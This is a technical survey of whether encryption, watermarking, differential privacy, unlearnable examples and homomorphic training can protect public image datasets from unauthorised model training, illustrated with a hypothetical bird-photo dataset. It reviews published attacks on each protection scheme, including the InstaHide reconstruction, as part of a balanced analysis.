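# Encryption, digital watermarking and differential privacy as copyright tools for public training datasets

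## What does the owner of a public dataset need protection from?

Developers train many image, speech and language models on public datasets, which anyone can download, usually under a licence that limits their use. The dataset owner, the party that releases the dataset and holds or claims rights in it, often wants to let researchers use it freely but keep commercial developers from using it. For example, researchers who request access to ImageNet, a large database of labelled photographs that Princeton and Stanford make available, agree to use it only for non-commercial research and education. If a researcher works for a company, the same terms bind the employer.

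The owner of a public dataset cannot see what happens to the files after someone downloads them. Three established techniques might help. Encryption turns data into a form that only the holder of a key can read. A digital watermark is a signal hidden in a file that lets the owner recognise a copy. Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record barely changes the distribution of a computation's results. Since 2020, papers on dataset protection have dismissed these techniques in a sentence or two each. Whether the dismissal is justified depends on which threats the owner faces.

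Research-only terms are less common than this literature suggests. *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) says that almost all released datasets allow only academic or educational use. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted 90,469 licence entries for datasets on Hugging Face, a large public host of datasets and models. About 71% were permissive, and about 5.5% barred commercial use. Even CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs used in much of the research on dataset protection, has no explicit licence, according to *LARP* (2025), a paper on filtering training data. But some datasets that do have research-only terms are very valuable. *X-Mark* (Kulkarni, Guo and Huang, 2026) gives the example of MIMIC, a collection of chest X-rays and health records. Its users must sign a data use agreement and take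 privacy training, but no technical measure stops them from passing the files on.

Licence restrictions on public datasets tend to get lost or ignored. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) describes two examples involving face datasets. Companies obtained MegaFace even though 69% of its images had licences that prohibited commercial use, and MS-Celeb-1M kept circulating through a file-sharing service after its creators withdrew it. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced licences from datasets to the models built on them. It found 89 models declared as trained on wukong100m, an image-text dataset whose licence forbids commercial use, and none of them carries the restriction forward. The missing restriction does not prove that anyone used the models commercially, but it leaves the next developer without a warning. The count also leaves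 out models with undeclared training data, and only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face have theirs declared.

### A research dataset and a commercial classifier

Suppose a university group publishes 100,000 photographs of birds, each with a label naming one of 200 species, under a licence for non-commercial research. A company downloads the collection, trains a classifier on it and sells access through an interface. A customer uploads a photograph and gets back the name of a species, perhaps with a probability for each of the 200. The company is the trainer, the party that trains a model on the dataset with or without permission. Here it has no permission, so this is unauthorised training: training in a way that the licence or the law does not allow. (Which rights the group really holds in such a collection is a legal question of its own.)

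Before release, the group can change the photographs however it likes, including by altering pixels, changing labels and adding pictures, and can keep a private record of every change. After release, it can only query the classifier as any customer would. The company is in a much stronger position because it holds a full copy of the dataset, which it can inspect, crop, compress, filter or mix with other data. It also chooses the model and the training procedure, and discloses neither. It may never have accepted the licence, because, as *CBW* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) points out, the copy could have come from somebody who redistributed it illegally.

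The group has what researchers call black-box access, meaning it can send a model inputs and read its outputs but can't see its weights or training data. Du, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 27 papers on detecting the unauthorised use of datasets and found that most assume only black-box access. Interfaces differ in how much they reveal. One that returns "goldfinch 0.83, siskin 0.11" gives the owner much more to work with than one that returns only "goldfinch".

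The group might want to prevent the training, by making the company's copy useless for building a classifier, or to prove that it happened, so that it can show a court or another third party what the company did. The literature does not always distinguish these goals. Li and colleagues said in 2022 that they aimed to "detect and prevent" unauthorised use, but the problem they formulated covers only detection. Researchers call this dataset ownership verification, which means testing a suspect model for signs that it was trained on a given dataset.

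Prevention is awkward here, largely regardless of technique, because the company and a permitted researcher download the same files and run the same sort of computation on them. They differ in what they do with the classifier afterwards. A barrier built into the data that spoils the photographs for the company therefore spoils them for the researcher too, unless the group starts deciding who gets access. Proof of misuse doesn't interfere with the researcher's work, but it comes only after the misuse, and it deters only a company that expects the group to notice its product and test it.

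Three requirements follow for any tool the group might use.

1. Permitted use stays unhindered. The group released the photographs so that people could train on them, and a tool that defeats this purpose protects a dataset nobody wants. Li and colleagues turn the requirement into an inequality, BA(*f*) − BA(*f̂*) < ζ. Here *f* is a model trained on the original data, *f̂* is one trained on the altered data, BA is accuracy on ordinary test examples, and ζ is the largest loss the owner will accept. If accuracy falls from 92% to 91%, the alteration passes with ζ at two percentage points and fails with ζ at half a point. Accuracy is a narrow measure, though. An altered chest X-ray also has to remain fit for diagnosis.

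2. The tool works without the trainer's cooperation. The company will not run a special training algorithm for the group's benefit, publish its training files or answer questions. It may also search the collection for anything suspicious and delete it, so an alteration has to escape notice or survive the attempt to remove it.

3. The tool leaves something visible from outside the model. The group sees only outputs, so any trace has to show up there. In the notation of Li and colleagues, the average distance between the outputs *f̂*(*x′*) and *f*(*x′*), over a set of specially prepared inputs *x′*, must exceed some threshold η. A tool that made unauthorised training impossible could skip this requirement, since there would be no model to examine.

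### How a model's answers can count as evidence

The simplest test the group could run is membership inference, which means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. It needs no preparation. Models tend to be more confident about examples they learned from than about new ones, so the group could submit its own bird photographs and see how confident the classifier is. But any competent bird classifier gives a confident answer for a clear photograph of a robin, even if its maker never used the dataset. Treating that confidence as proof would produce a false positive, in which the group accuses a trainer who did not use the dataset.

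Statisticians measure how surprising a result is with a p-value, which here is the probability of a result at least as extreme if the company did not use the data. Suppose the group has 20 test pictures and knows that a classifier with no connection to the dataset would give a certain telltale answer to each with probability one half, independently of the others. The company's classifier gives the telltale answer 17 times. An unrelated classifier would do so 17 or more times with probability 1,351/1,048,576, so the p-value is about 0.0013. This is not the probability that the company is innocent, which also depends on how plausible the accusation was to begin with.

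The owner makes an accusation when the p-value falls below a threshold chosen in advance. *Open-sourced Dataset Protection via Backdoor Watermarking* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), the first paper to propose this kind of verification, used the conventional 0.05. If the test is well calibrated, the owner will falsely accuse about one in 20 innocent models at that threshold. When Kulkarni and colleagues applied an earlier verification method to an innocent model, the p-value was 0.058, just above the threshold, while their own method gave 0.41 in the same situation.

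Two papers on membership inference explain why the false positive rate matters more than overall accuracy. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues for judging such tests by how many true members they catch while wrongly flagging at most, say, 0.1% of non-members. Most earlier tests did poorly by that measure. The calculation in the bird example depends on knowing how an innocent model would behave, which is the "one half". *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that an accuser has no sound way to find this out for ordinary training records.

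### The claim that the three tools cannot help

The dismissal of the classical tools began in 2020, when Li and colleagues rejected anonymisation, encryption and watermarking for the same reason. They argued that these tools are meant to keep unauthorised people away from data, whereas an open dataset is open to everyone. This is an odd reason to reject watermarking, because a watermark doesn't restrict access. In 2022 Li and colleagues replaced anonymisation with differential privacy on the list and gave a separate reason for rejecting each tool, and the list has stayed much the same since.

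The argument reappears in *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2022), *Domain Watermark* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023), *Forging the Unforgeable* (2024) and *CBW*. The 2020 paper said only that the older tools were "not suitable", but by 2023 Guo and colleagues were calling dataset ownership verification the only feasible approach. The most recent version, in *From Compression to Accountability* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), is milder, saying only that it is often difficult to balance accessibility with protection using the conventional tools.

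The reasons have moved about more than the conclusion has.

| Paper | Encryption | Digital watermarking | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2020 | Restricts access, but the data are open to all | Same reason | Not mentioned |
| Li and colleagues, 2022 (black-box verification) | Hinders the dataset's normal functions | Infringers do not disclose their training data | Hinders the dataset's normal functions; elsewhere, needs control of training |
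| Li and colleagues, 2022 (untargeted watermark) | Hinders access or function | By elimination, "no effect" | Needs control of training |
| Guo and colleagues, 2023 | Hinders access | Needs information about training that infringers withhold | Same reason as watermarking |
| *Forging the Unforgeable*, 2024 | Needs access control or supervision of training, with no word on which | Same | Same |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | Blocks public access | Works only if infringers disclose their samples | Needs control of the infringer's training |
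| Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026 | Not discussed | Trained models hardly inherit the mark | Not discussed |
| Liang and colleagues, 2026 | Struggles to balance access and protection | Same | Same |

Li and colleagues (2022) are least consistent about differential privacy. In their introduction, they write that it hinders the normal functions of the protected dataset. A page later, in their review of related work, they object that it requires manipulating the training process. These objections concern different procedures. The first makes sense if the bird group adds noise to its photographs before releasing them, which would impair permitted uses. The second makes sense if the noise is added while the company trains its classifier, because the group would then depend on the company's cooperation. Either objection might be sound, but Li and colleagues do not specify which procedure they mean.

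Three of the eight papers argue against watermarking on the grounds that companies don't disclose their training data. The group's hidden signal may be intact in the company's files, but the company never shows anyone the files. However, if the signal passed from the photographs into the classifier's behaviour, the group could look for it with queries, without seeing the files. The argument therefore works only if ordinary watermarks do not carry over into models. Kulkarni and colleagues are the only ones in the table to state this assumption outright, though they hedge it by writing that traditional watermarking "may not be suitable" for the purpose.

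The objection to encryption is the most stable and the closest to a deduction. Researchers cannot read the photographs without the key, but if the group publishes it, the company can read them too. However, in the untargeted-watermark paper, Li and colleagues mention methods that encrypt only part of the information, such as image backgrounds or the link between images and labels. They reject these methods too, without explaining why the same objection applies.

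None of the passages reports an experiment on the tools it rejects. The experiments in the 2022 paper on black-box verification cover six datasets of images, text and graphs, but they measure the method the paper proposes. Nearly all of these papers propose a new mark meant to survive training, except *Forging the Unforgeable*, which is about counterfeit marks. Related-work sections usually dismiss older tools to make the case for a new one. The dismissals here may still be right, but nobody had much reason to look for the best version of each older tool.

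The number of papers repeating the claim also adds little support, because many of them share authors. Yiming Li is an author of at least five of the eight papers in the table, and Junfeng Guo, joint first author of one of those five, is also an author of *X-Mark*. Parts of the claim may need no experiment, such as the point that an encrypted file is unreadable without its key. But whether a classifier learns an ordinary watermark from its training images is an empirical question, which a researcher could settle by marking some images, training a classifier on them and checking whether it learned the mark.

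## Can a dataset be encrypted and still be public?

An encryption program uses a key, a string of random digits, to turn a file into unreadable ciphertext, and uses the same key to turn it back. AES, the cipher behind most encrypted web traffic and disk drives, can use keys of 256 binary digits. That allows about 10⁷⁷ keys, far more than anyone could try. The bird group's 100,000 photographs might fill 50 gigabytes, but their key would fill only 32 bytes.

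Suppose the group encrypts the photographs and their labels and posts the ciphertext on its website. The company can download it but can't train a bird classifier on it, because a network learns from regularities in its examples and good ciphertext has none. AES in normal use mixes a fresh random value into every file, so even two copies of the same photograph encrypt differently, and a network trained on the result should do no better than guessing. Weaker ciphers leave some regularities that a network can learn from. In *Learnable Image Encryption*, Tanaka (2018) trained a network on CIFAR-10 images scrambled with a cipher called the combined cat map. The network reached 46.8% accuracy, compared with 88.4% for one trained on plain images and 10% for guessing.

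Encryption could therefore prevent the training, but only if the group keeps the key from the company, which rules out publishing it. If the group sends the key only to researchers it has approved, it shuts out the company along with everyone else who hasn't applied, and the dataset is no longer public. An approved researcher has to decrypt the photographs before training on them, as Tanaka points out, and from then on holds ordinary image files. The researcher can train one classifier for a thesis and another for a start-up, or hand the files to a friend at the company, and the cipher has no bearing on any of it. (Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it, is an exception with problems of its own.)

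The group could get much the same result without cryptography by putting the files behind a login and approving each account. ImageNet and MIMIC already require users to agree to terms before they get access. This has the same limit as encryption, since an approved user ends up with readable files. Encryption is more convenient because the ciphertext can sit on any mirror or file-sharing network, where a break-in exposes nothing. But it also makes the dataset easier to leak, since a key fits in a text message and opens every copy of the ciphertext already in circulation, whereas leaking a gated dataset means moving 50 gigabytes. Either way, the group has a list of people who accepted the terms, which narrows the search if a copy leaks.

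Encrypting only part of the dataset doesn't help much either. Suppose the group leaves the photographs readable and encrypts the species labels. Anyone can browse the collection, but a researcher who wants to train on it needs the key to read the labels. The company may manage without the key by paying people to label the birds or running the photographs through an existing classifier. If the group encrypts the backgrounds instead, the company can still train on the birds.

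### Learnable encryption

Tanaka was working on a different problem, in which the owner of surveillance footage wants a contractor to train a network on it, but the people in the footage don't want the contractor to see them. Learnable encryption scrambles data so that people can't read it but a neural network can still learn from it. Tanaka's procedure for images has five steps.

1. Divide the image into square blocks. Tanaka used blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, so a CIFAR image of 32 by 32 pixels gives 64 of them.
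2. Split each colour value in two. A pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, each made of eight binary digits. The value 181, or 10110101 in binary, becomes 1011 and 0101, which are 11 and 5. A block now holds 96 small numbers.
3. Reverse the intensity at randomly chosen positions, so that 11 becomes 15 − 11 = 4.
4. Shuffle the positions within the block at random.
5. Join the small numbers into colour values again and reassemble the image.

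The random choices act as the key, and every block is scrambled in the same way. To a person, the result looks like coloured static. Tanaka gave the network a first layer that processes one block at a time, using the same weights for every block. These weights can compensate for the scrambling because it doesn't change from block to block.

MaungMaung and Kiya (2022), in *Privacy-Preserving Image Classification Using Isotropic Network*, explain this compensation for vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and multiply each patch by a learned matrix. Write a patch as a row of numbers *x*, and let *E* be the matrix that a network would learn from plain images. Vision models usually rescale brightness to run from −1 to 1, so a brightness of 0.8 becomes 0.6, and its inverse, 0.2, becomes −0.6. Inverting a pixel therefore only flips a sign. If the scrambling shuffles and inverts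 pixels, it amounts to multiplying *x* by a matrix *S* that has a single 1 or −1 in each row and column. A network trained on scrambled patches can learn *E′* = *S*ᵀ*E*, and then

(*xS*)*E′* = *xSS*ᵀ*E* = *xE*.

Everything after the first layer can be exactly the same as it would be with plain photographs. For schemes that treat different blocks differently, the match is only approximate, as MaungMaung and Kiya note about their own scheme.

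The accuracy figures are consistent with the algebra. A network trained on images scrambled with Tanaka's method reached 86.3% on CIFAR-10, about two points below the figure for plain images. On CIFAR-100 it reached 56.8%, compared with 59.1% for plain images. Scrambling would therefore give the bird group the opposite of what it needs, because ornithologists could no longer see the birds and the company would still have a training set nearly as good as the original.

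A classifier trained on scrambled photographs needs scrambled photographs as input, so MaungMaung and Kiya encrypt the test images with the same secret key. In principle, the group could publish scrambled training and test sets and keep the key. Researchers could use them to compare learning algorithms, but the company's classifier would fail on its customers' pictures, which are not scrambled.

This would probably not hold up. By the equation above, the scrambling need only affect the first layer, so the company could keep the rest of the network and retrain that layer on some plain bird photographs of its own. An experiment in the other direction suggests that this would take little training. *Effective Fine-Tuning of Vision Transformers with Low-Rank Adaptation for Privacy-Preserving Image Classification* (2025) started with a network trained on plain images and adapted it to encrypted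 ones by training 0.71 million parameters, about 0.8% as many as in full fine-tuning. The adapted network did better on encrypted images than a fully fine-tuned one.

The scrambling is also much weaker than ordinary encryption. Attackers can recover visual information from images scrambled by Tanaka's method using the scrambled images alone. Later schemes also move whole blocks around the picture, which defeated those attacks. MaungMaung and Kiya (2023) then got around that defence in *Generative Model-Based Attack on Learnable Image Encryption for Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning*. They found that two scrambled versions of an image get high similarity scores from CLIP, an image-recognition model, often above 0.9, even when the keys differ. An attacker who knows the algorithm can therefore scramble other pictures with made-up keys, train an image generator to reverse the process and apply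 it to the target. The output can show features such as a person's hair colour or glasses, though it does not reproduce the original photograph.

Researchers have continued to study these schemes as a way to protect privacy. *Privacy-Preserving Object Detection for Vision Transformer-Based Models* (2026) multiplies each block of an image by a secret matrix and uses a network to locate objects in the transformed image.

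### Instance encoding and InstaHide

Learnable encryption is one of a family of methods in which the owner transforms a training set, releases the transformed version to everyone and lets an ordinary learning algorithm run on it. *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (Carlini, Deng and colleagues, 2020) studies this family and calls an encoding useful if a model trained on the encoded data is about as accurate as one trained on the originals, and if someone who has the encoded data would find it difficult to learn sensitive facts about the originals. Either condition is easy to meet alone, the first by publishing photographs unchanged and the second by replacing each one with a black square.

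Carlini and colleagues define the privacy condition precisely through a game. An adversary chooses two photographs with the same label, such as two goldfinches. The owner flips a coin to choose one, adds it to a dataset, encodes the whole dataset and gives the adversary the result. The adversary then guesses which photograph was added. Blind guessing succeeds half the time, and the adversary's advantage is the amount by which its success rate exceeds that.

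Their first theorem is that no encoding that permits even slightly better-than-chance learning can reduce this advantage to zero. For a dataset of *n* examples, some adversary has an advantage of at least (0.99 − 2δ)/3*n*, where δ is the probability that learning fails. The bound depends on *n* because datasets for two different tasks must lead to different classifiers, and one dataset can be turned into the other by swapping one example at a time. At least one of the *n* swaps must account for 1/*n* or more of the difference, and an adversary can look for it.

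This bound is small. With 100 photographs and δ = 0, the adversary guesses correctly about 50.3% of the time, and with 100,000 photographs about 50.0003%. Cryptographers want the adversary's advantage to shrink much faster than 1/*n*, so the theorem rules out the kind of guarantee they normally want. It doesn't show that anyone can reconstruct a picture. It also assumes that the encoder's only information about the task comes from the data, since an encoder with a built-in method for telling the birds apart could output that method and leave out the photographs.

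A further theorem, more damaging in practice, covers encodings that handle images and labels separately and support many unrelated classification tasks. If a network can learn from the encoded photographs whether a bird is red, whether it is flying and whether there is snow on the ground, the answers for one encoded photograph form a fingerprint. With enough questions and accurate enough classifiers, an adversary can tell two encoded photographs apart almost every time.

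InstaHide was the leading scheme of this sort and won second place in the 2020 Bell Labs Prize. It blends two private images with several public ones, using random weights that add to 1, and then flips the sign of each pixel value at random. It blends the labels of the two private images with the same weights. Its inventors published a challenge of 5,000 encoded images made from 100 private photographs. Each encoded image was a blend of six images.

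Carlini and colleagues recovered all 100 private photographs. They first took the absolute value of every pixel, which cancels the sign flips, so 0.3 and −0.3 both become 0.3. Then they trained a network to detect whether two encodings share a private photograph. It was right 91% of the time, and 96% when it compared an encoding with four others at once. They used its results to sort the encodings into 100 overlapping groups, one for each private photograph. Each photograph appeared in about 100 encodings, mixed with different images each time, so the other images largely averaged out. They inferred most of the mixing weights from the blended labels, then approximately solved the large system of equations that remained. The attack took less than an hour and produced nearly identical copies. They could confirm this because a separate attack on InstaHide's random number generator revealed the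 true images.

Mixing more images into each encoding was meant to strengthen the scheme, but it made the attack work better. An attacker who has the public images can often recover a private one from a single encoding. NeuraCrypt, a later proposal, passes images through a network with random weights. MaungMaung and Kiya report that attackers solved its first challenge by matching every encoded image to its plain original.

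Even a flawless instance encoding wouldn't help the bird group, because anyone could train on the encoded data. The broken schemes matter to fewer owners, such as a photographer who would allow training on her pictures but doesn't want people to have the pictures themselves.

### Unlearnable examples

An owner who wants to stop unauthorised training needs the reverse of learnable encryption, which is data that people can view normally but from which networks learn little. Researchers call such data unlearnable examples. The best-known version, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds faint noise to each image. Peng and Chen (2022), in *Learnability Lock*, describe how the owner chooses it. Let *f* be a network with weights θ, *x* an image, *y* its label and δ the noise. The loss *L* measures how wrong the network's answer is. The owner solves

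min over θ of 𝔼[ min over δ of *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) ], with no pixel changing by more than ε.

The usual value of ε is 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, so a pixel at 120 stays between 112 and 128. The owner alternates between training a network and adjusting the noise to reduce that network's errors. This protects the data because training works by correcting errors, and once the noise alone is enough to predict the label, few errors remain to correct. If every goldfinch carries one faint pattern and every siskin another, the network can label every training image correctly by recognising the patterns. A customer's photograph has neither pattern, so the classifier does little better than guess.

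The effect is large under favorable conditions. In *Reversible Unlearnable Examples*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained models on a commercial Baidu platform that doesn't disclose its network or training method to users. Huang-type noise cut accuracy from 92.2% to 19.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 67.0% to 37.2% on a dataset of cat and dog breeds.

Unlearnable examples reduce accuracy for permitted researchers as much as for anyone else, by 72.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and a larger drop means they work better. That is not a problem for an illustrator who objects to all training, but it rules the method out for the bird group.

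The noise may also fail to stop the company. The simplest countermeasure is adversarial training, in which the trainer adds its own worst-case noise to make the network rely on more robust features. Peng and Chen recovered 85.9% accuracy this way on CIFAR-10 images with Huang's noise, but it took a lot of computation. In *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023) found that networks learn real image features early in training, before they start relying on the noise. They devised a staged training procedure that prevents this shift, and it defeated every leading protection method of the time.

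The most serious problem in recent work is that unlearnable noise can fail when developers fine-tune a network already trained on millions of other images, and few would train an image classifier from nothing. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, tested six earlier kinds of noise on such pretrained networks. ResNet-18 reached 84.1% accuracy with clean CIFAR-10 images, 61.8% with Huang's noise and 82.7% with another method. One of the six held accuracy down to 23.2%, but that rose to 71.4% with the larger ResNet-50. The pretrained network already has features for wings and wheels, so it can classify the images without the shortcut. The protection gradually came back as Li and colleagues replaced the pretrained layers with random ones.

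Their remedy, BAIT, makes the noise override the image content. To protect a photograph of a car, for example, the owner adds the pattern meant for frogs and adjusts it until a pretrained network classifies the photograph as a frog. A network fine-tuned on the protected data then relies on the patterns despite its earlier training. BAIT held ResNet-18's accuracy to 14.4% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. On CIFAR-100, where guessing gives 1%, accuracy reached 20.8%, so the network still learned something. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) examines the same weakness when the trainer freezes some of the pretrained layers, and proposes a different remedy.

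It is doubtful that such repairs will last, because the group can't change its noise after release, while the company can wait for better countermeasures and apply them to the copy it already has. The company may also want the photographs for a task other than the one the group had in mind, and Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, question whether protected data stay unlearnable across tasks. *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (2024) offers a guaranteed upper limit on the accuracy that a classifier trained on the protected data can reach. But the limit applies only to particular classifiers, and the group can't make the company use one of those.

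Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, surveyed 48 methods for making visual data unlearnable, including methods aimed at image generators. They credit only three with tests outside the laboratory, on services or people the inventors did not control, and none with sustained use.

The noise can also deter unauthorised use by lowering the accuracy of a model trained on a mix of protected and clean images. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), a network trained on half of CIFAR-10 reached 91.2% accuracy, but only 69.7% when unlearnable images were added to that half. A company with plenty of other bird photographs would do better to leave out the group's collection, which is what the group wanted. But the company first has to notice the harm, and the noise also harms models trained by permitted researchers who combine datasets.

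### Unlearnable examples with a key

If the owner could switch the protection off for chosen users, permitted training might survive. Peng and Chen proposed this in 2022 under the name learnability lock. In its simpler form, the owner multiplies each pixel by a number *w* close to 1 and adds a number *b* close to 0:

*x′* = *wx* + *b*.

The numbers *w* and *b* depend on the pixel's position and the image's class, and together they make up the key. If a pixel has brightness 0.500 on a scale from 0 to 1, with *w* = 1.01 and *b* = −0.012, its published value is 1.01 × 0.500 − 0.012 = 0.493. A key holder computes (0.493 + 0.012)/1.01 to recover 0.500. Wang and colleagues use a simpler rule. They add one fixed noise pattern to every image in a class, and key holders subtract it.

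Both methods work as their inventors claim, at least against a trainer who makes no special effort to get around them. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

| Method and dataset | Original data | Locked data, no key | Unlocked with key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and Chen, CIFAR-10 | 91.6 | 12.4 | 90.7 |
| Peng and Chen, 10 ImageNet classes | 81.6 | 10.0 | 81.9 |
| Wang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 90.3 | 11.8 | 90.0 |
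| Wang and colleagues, 100 ImageNet classes | 72.8 | 6.8 | 72.2 |

(The rows for Peng and Chen show ResNet-18 with the simpler lock, and those for Wang and colleagues average five networks at their weakest noise setting.)

The literature's objection that encryption blocks access does not apply to these locks, because anyone can download the bird photographs, look at them, check the labels and cite the collection. The objection that encryption hinders the dataset's normal functions still applies, because most people download a training set to train on it, which requires the group's approval. Some owners would be content with that, such as an archive of paintings that might want visitors but no unlicensed training. The blanket dismissal of encryption goes too far for such owners, although it is right for an owner who wants open research use.

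Peng and Chen found that the key for one locked copy does not open another copy of the same data, with accuracy staying below 20%. Their lock also resisted adversarial training better than Huang's noise did, but a trainer without the key could still reach 65.5% accuracy on the simpler version of the lock.

The company may not need a special training method if it can find a few of the original photographs, which the photographers might also display on their own websites. With Wang and colleagues' method, subtracting one original from its protected version gives almost exactly the noise used for that whole species. Two hundred originals, one per species, would therefore unlock all 100,000 photographs. Peng and Chen's simpler lock has two unknowns per pixel, *w* and *b*, so two originals per species are enough to recover them, apart from rounding errors. More complicated locks can't be solved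 with simple algebra, but *BridgePure* (2024) shows that a small number of matched pairs of original and protected images is enough to train a generative model that removes many kinds of protective noise. Any approved user of a keyed dataset can produce thousands of such pairs.

Wang and colleagues add the same noise to a whole class, although Peng and Chen had warned against this because an attacker can detect or reverse-engineer the noise. Using one pattern per class keeps the key small, which matters because the group has to send it to every approved user.

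*Ungeneralizable Examples* (2024) instead ties permission to a specific network. A generator alters the images so that only one authorised network can learn from them. Users never receive the originals, so an approved user has no readable copy to leak. But the method suits an owner with a single licensee better than a research community, whose members want to try networks that the owner does not know about.

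As with ordinary encryption, an approved user who unlocks the photographs with a key can train anything on them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that somebody might steal or buy the key and redistribute clean copies, so they add a digital watermark that can be read with or without the noise. It hides a 64-bit message in each of the larger images, and their software misread fewer than 0.3% of the bits with the weakest noise. If the unlocked bird photographs turn up on a file-sharing site, the group can use the watermark to show where they came from, but it doesn't help if the company only trains on them privately.

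## Can a model be trained without its trainer seeing the data?

Anyone who trains on an ordinarily encrypted dataset has to decrypt it first. Homomorphic encryption removes that step, while a secure hardware enclave decrypts the data only inside a part of the computer that its operator can't look into. With either one, a company could train on the bird group's photographs without holding a readable copy.

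### Training on encrypted data

A toy cipher shows the principle. An owner hides the numbers 12 and 30 by adding the secret numbers 500 and 700, and sends 512 and 730 to a server. The server adds them and returns 1,242. The owner subtracts 1,200 and gets 42, the correct sum, although nobody at the server could have known any of the original numbers. Real homomorphic schemes handle multiplication as well. If *E* encrypts and *D* decrypts, then for every function *f* that the scheme supports there is a function *g* that the server can run on ciphertexts, such that

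*f*(*x*) = *D*(*g*(*E*(*x*))).

Additions and multiplications are nearly enough to train a neural network. The main obstacle is that most networks replace negative values with zero between layers, and no fixed combination of additions and multiplications can do this exactly. *ReBoot* (Pirillo and Colombo, 2025) uses the formula *z*² + *z* instead.

1. The owner generates a secret key for decryption and public keys that let the server compute on ciphertexts. The owner encrypts the images, their labels and the network's initial weights, and sends them to the server.
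2. The server computes predictions by multiplying encrypted pixel values by encrypted weights, adding up the products and applying *z*² + *z*.
3. It subtracts the encrypted labels from the predictions and works out the gradient, which measures how much each weight contributed to the error.
4. It multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights.
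5. It refreshes the ciphertexts, which wear out with use, and goes back to step 2 with the next images.
6. After the last update, the owner decrypts the finished weights.

A network with a single weight of 0.5 multiplies its input by that weight, so for an input of 2 it predicts 1. If the label is 0.7, the error is 0.3 and the gradient is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.06 = 0.44. The server does the same arithmetic, but its operator can read only the learning rate.

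Refreshing is necessary because a ciphertext can go through only a limited number of multiplications in a row. The server can refresh it without the secret key, through a procedure called bootstrapping, but bootstrapping itself takes many multiplications. In Pirillo and Colombo's smallest network, a ciphertext can go through 24 in a row, and bootstrapping uses 16 of them, leaving 8 for training. Standard training lengthens the chain of multiplications by passing errors back through every layer. Pirillo and Colombo instead attach a small classifier to each layer so that the layer can learn from its own errors. By their formula, this shortens the chain by 22 multiplications in a network with ten hidden layers.

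### Control over the finished model

The bird group could post its homomorphic ciphertexts publicly. The company could train on them using its own computers, but the resulting classifier would be encrypted, and so would its answer for a customer's photograph. Only the group could decrypt the weights. It could therefore decide, for each model, who gets a usable classifier and on what terms, whereas ordinary encryption controls only who can read the files.

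However, the group would have to take part in every project, because a permitted researcher would need it to decrypt each finished model, including the failures. Even with the ciphertexts in public, the group would be running a controlled service. The usual objection to encryption therefore still holds for open release, but it is much weaker for a hospital that would never have published its scans, since a training service gives researchers more than they had before.

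The company could also use the decryption service to steal photographs. It could take some encrypted photographs, add random numbers of its own choosing to every pixel and submit the result as a set of weights. The group would decrypt what looks like a list of random numbers and return it. The company could then subtract the numbers it had added to recover the photographs. A file of 6,832 weights has room for 34 images of 14 by 14 pixels. The group could check that a submitted model classifies birds, but a large network could do that and still have room for stolen photographs.

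Mihara (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, does not address this problem because it assumes the server follows the protocol. The protocol also lets the key holder see every finished model, which a company might not accept. To add its own photographs, the company would have to encrypt them under the group's key.

### What encrypted training costs

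Encrypted training has become much faster, but it is still limited to very small networks. In *ReBoot*, Pirillo and Colombo's smallest network, with one hidden layer of 32 neurons, needed 190 seconds for each training step and 76 gigabytes of memory. Their largest had three hidden layers and needed 214 gigabytes. Bootstrapping took up to 86% of the time. Encrypted training matched the accuracy of unencrypted training for the smallest network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, but it was so slow that they ran most of their other accuracy tests without encryption. *ReBoot* doesn't cover convolutional networks, the usual choice for photographs before vision transformers. *Revisiting ML Training under Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) reports 58 to 600 seconds per step on MNIST, depending on the algorithm and the number of processor threads, and leaves general neural networks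 to future work.

Mihara moved the encrypted arithmetic, including bootstrapping, from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor (GPU). With the same network and settings, the average time per update fell from 142 to 2.7 seconds. The network had 196 inputs, 32 hidden neurons and 16 outputs, and trained on 4,800 MNIST digits reduced to 14 by 14 pixels. Ten passes over these images took 2,967 seconds on one RTX 4090. The trained network classified 90.35% of test images correctly, compared with 90.41% for an identical network trained without encryption. This was a single run from one set of starting weights, but it suggests that encryption slows training but reduces accuracy very little.

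Mihara's training run made ten passes over 4,800 images, or 48,000 image passes, at about 0.062 seconds each. Training on ImageNet commonly takes 90 passes over 1.28 million images, which would take about 82 days at that rate. Ninety passes over the bird group's 100,000 photographs would take more than six days. These figures assume Mihara's network, which has 6,832 weights. A ResNet-50 has about 25 million, and its usual input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The times are only illustrative, because more GPUs would shorten them and a realistic network would lengthen them by an amount nobody has measured.

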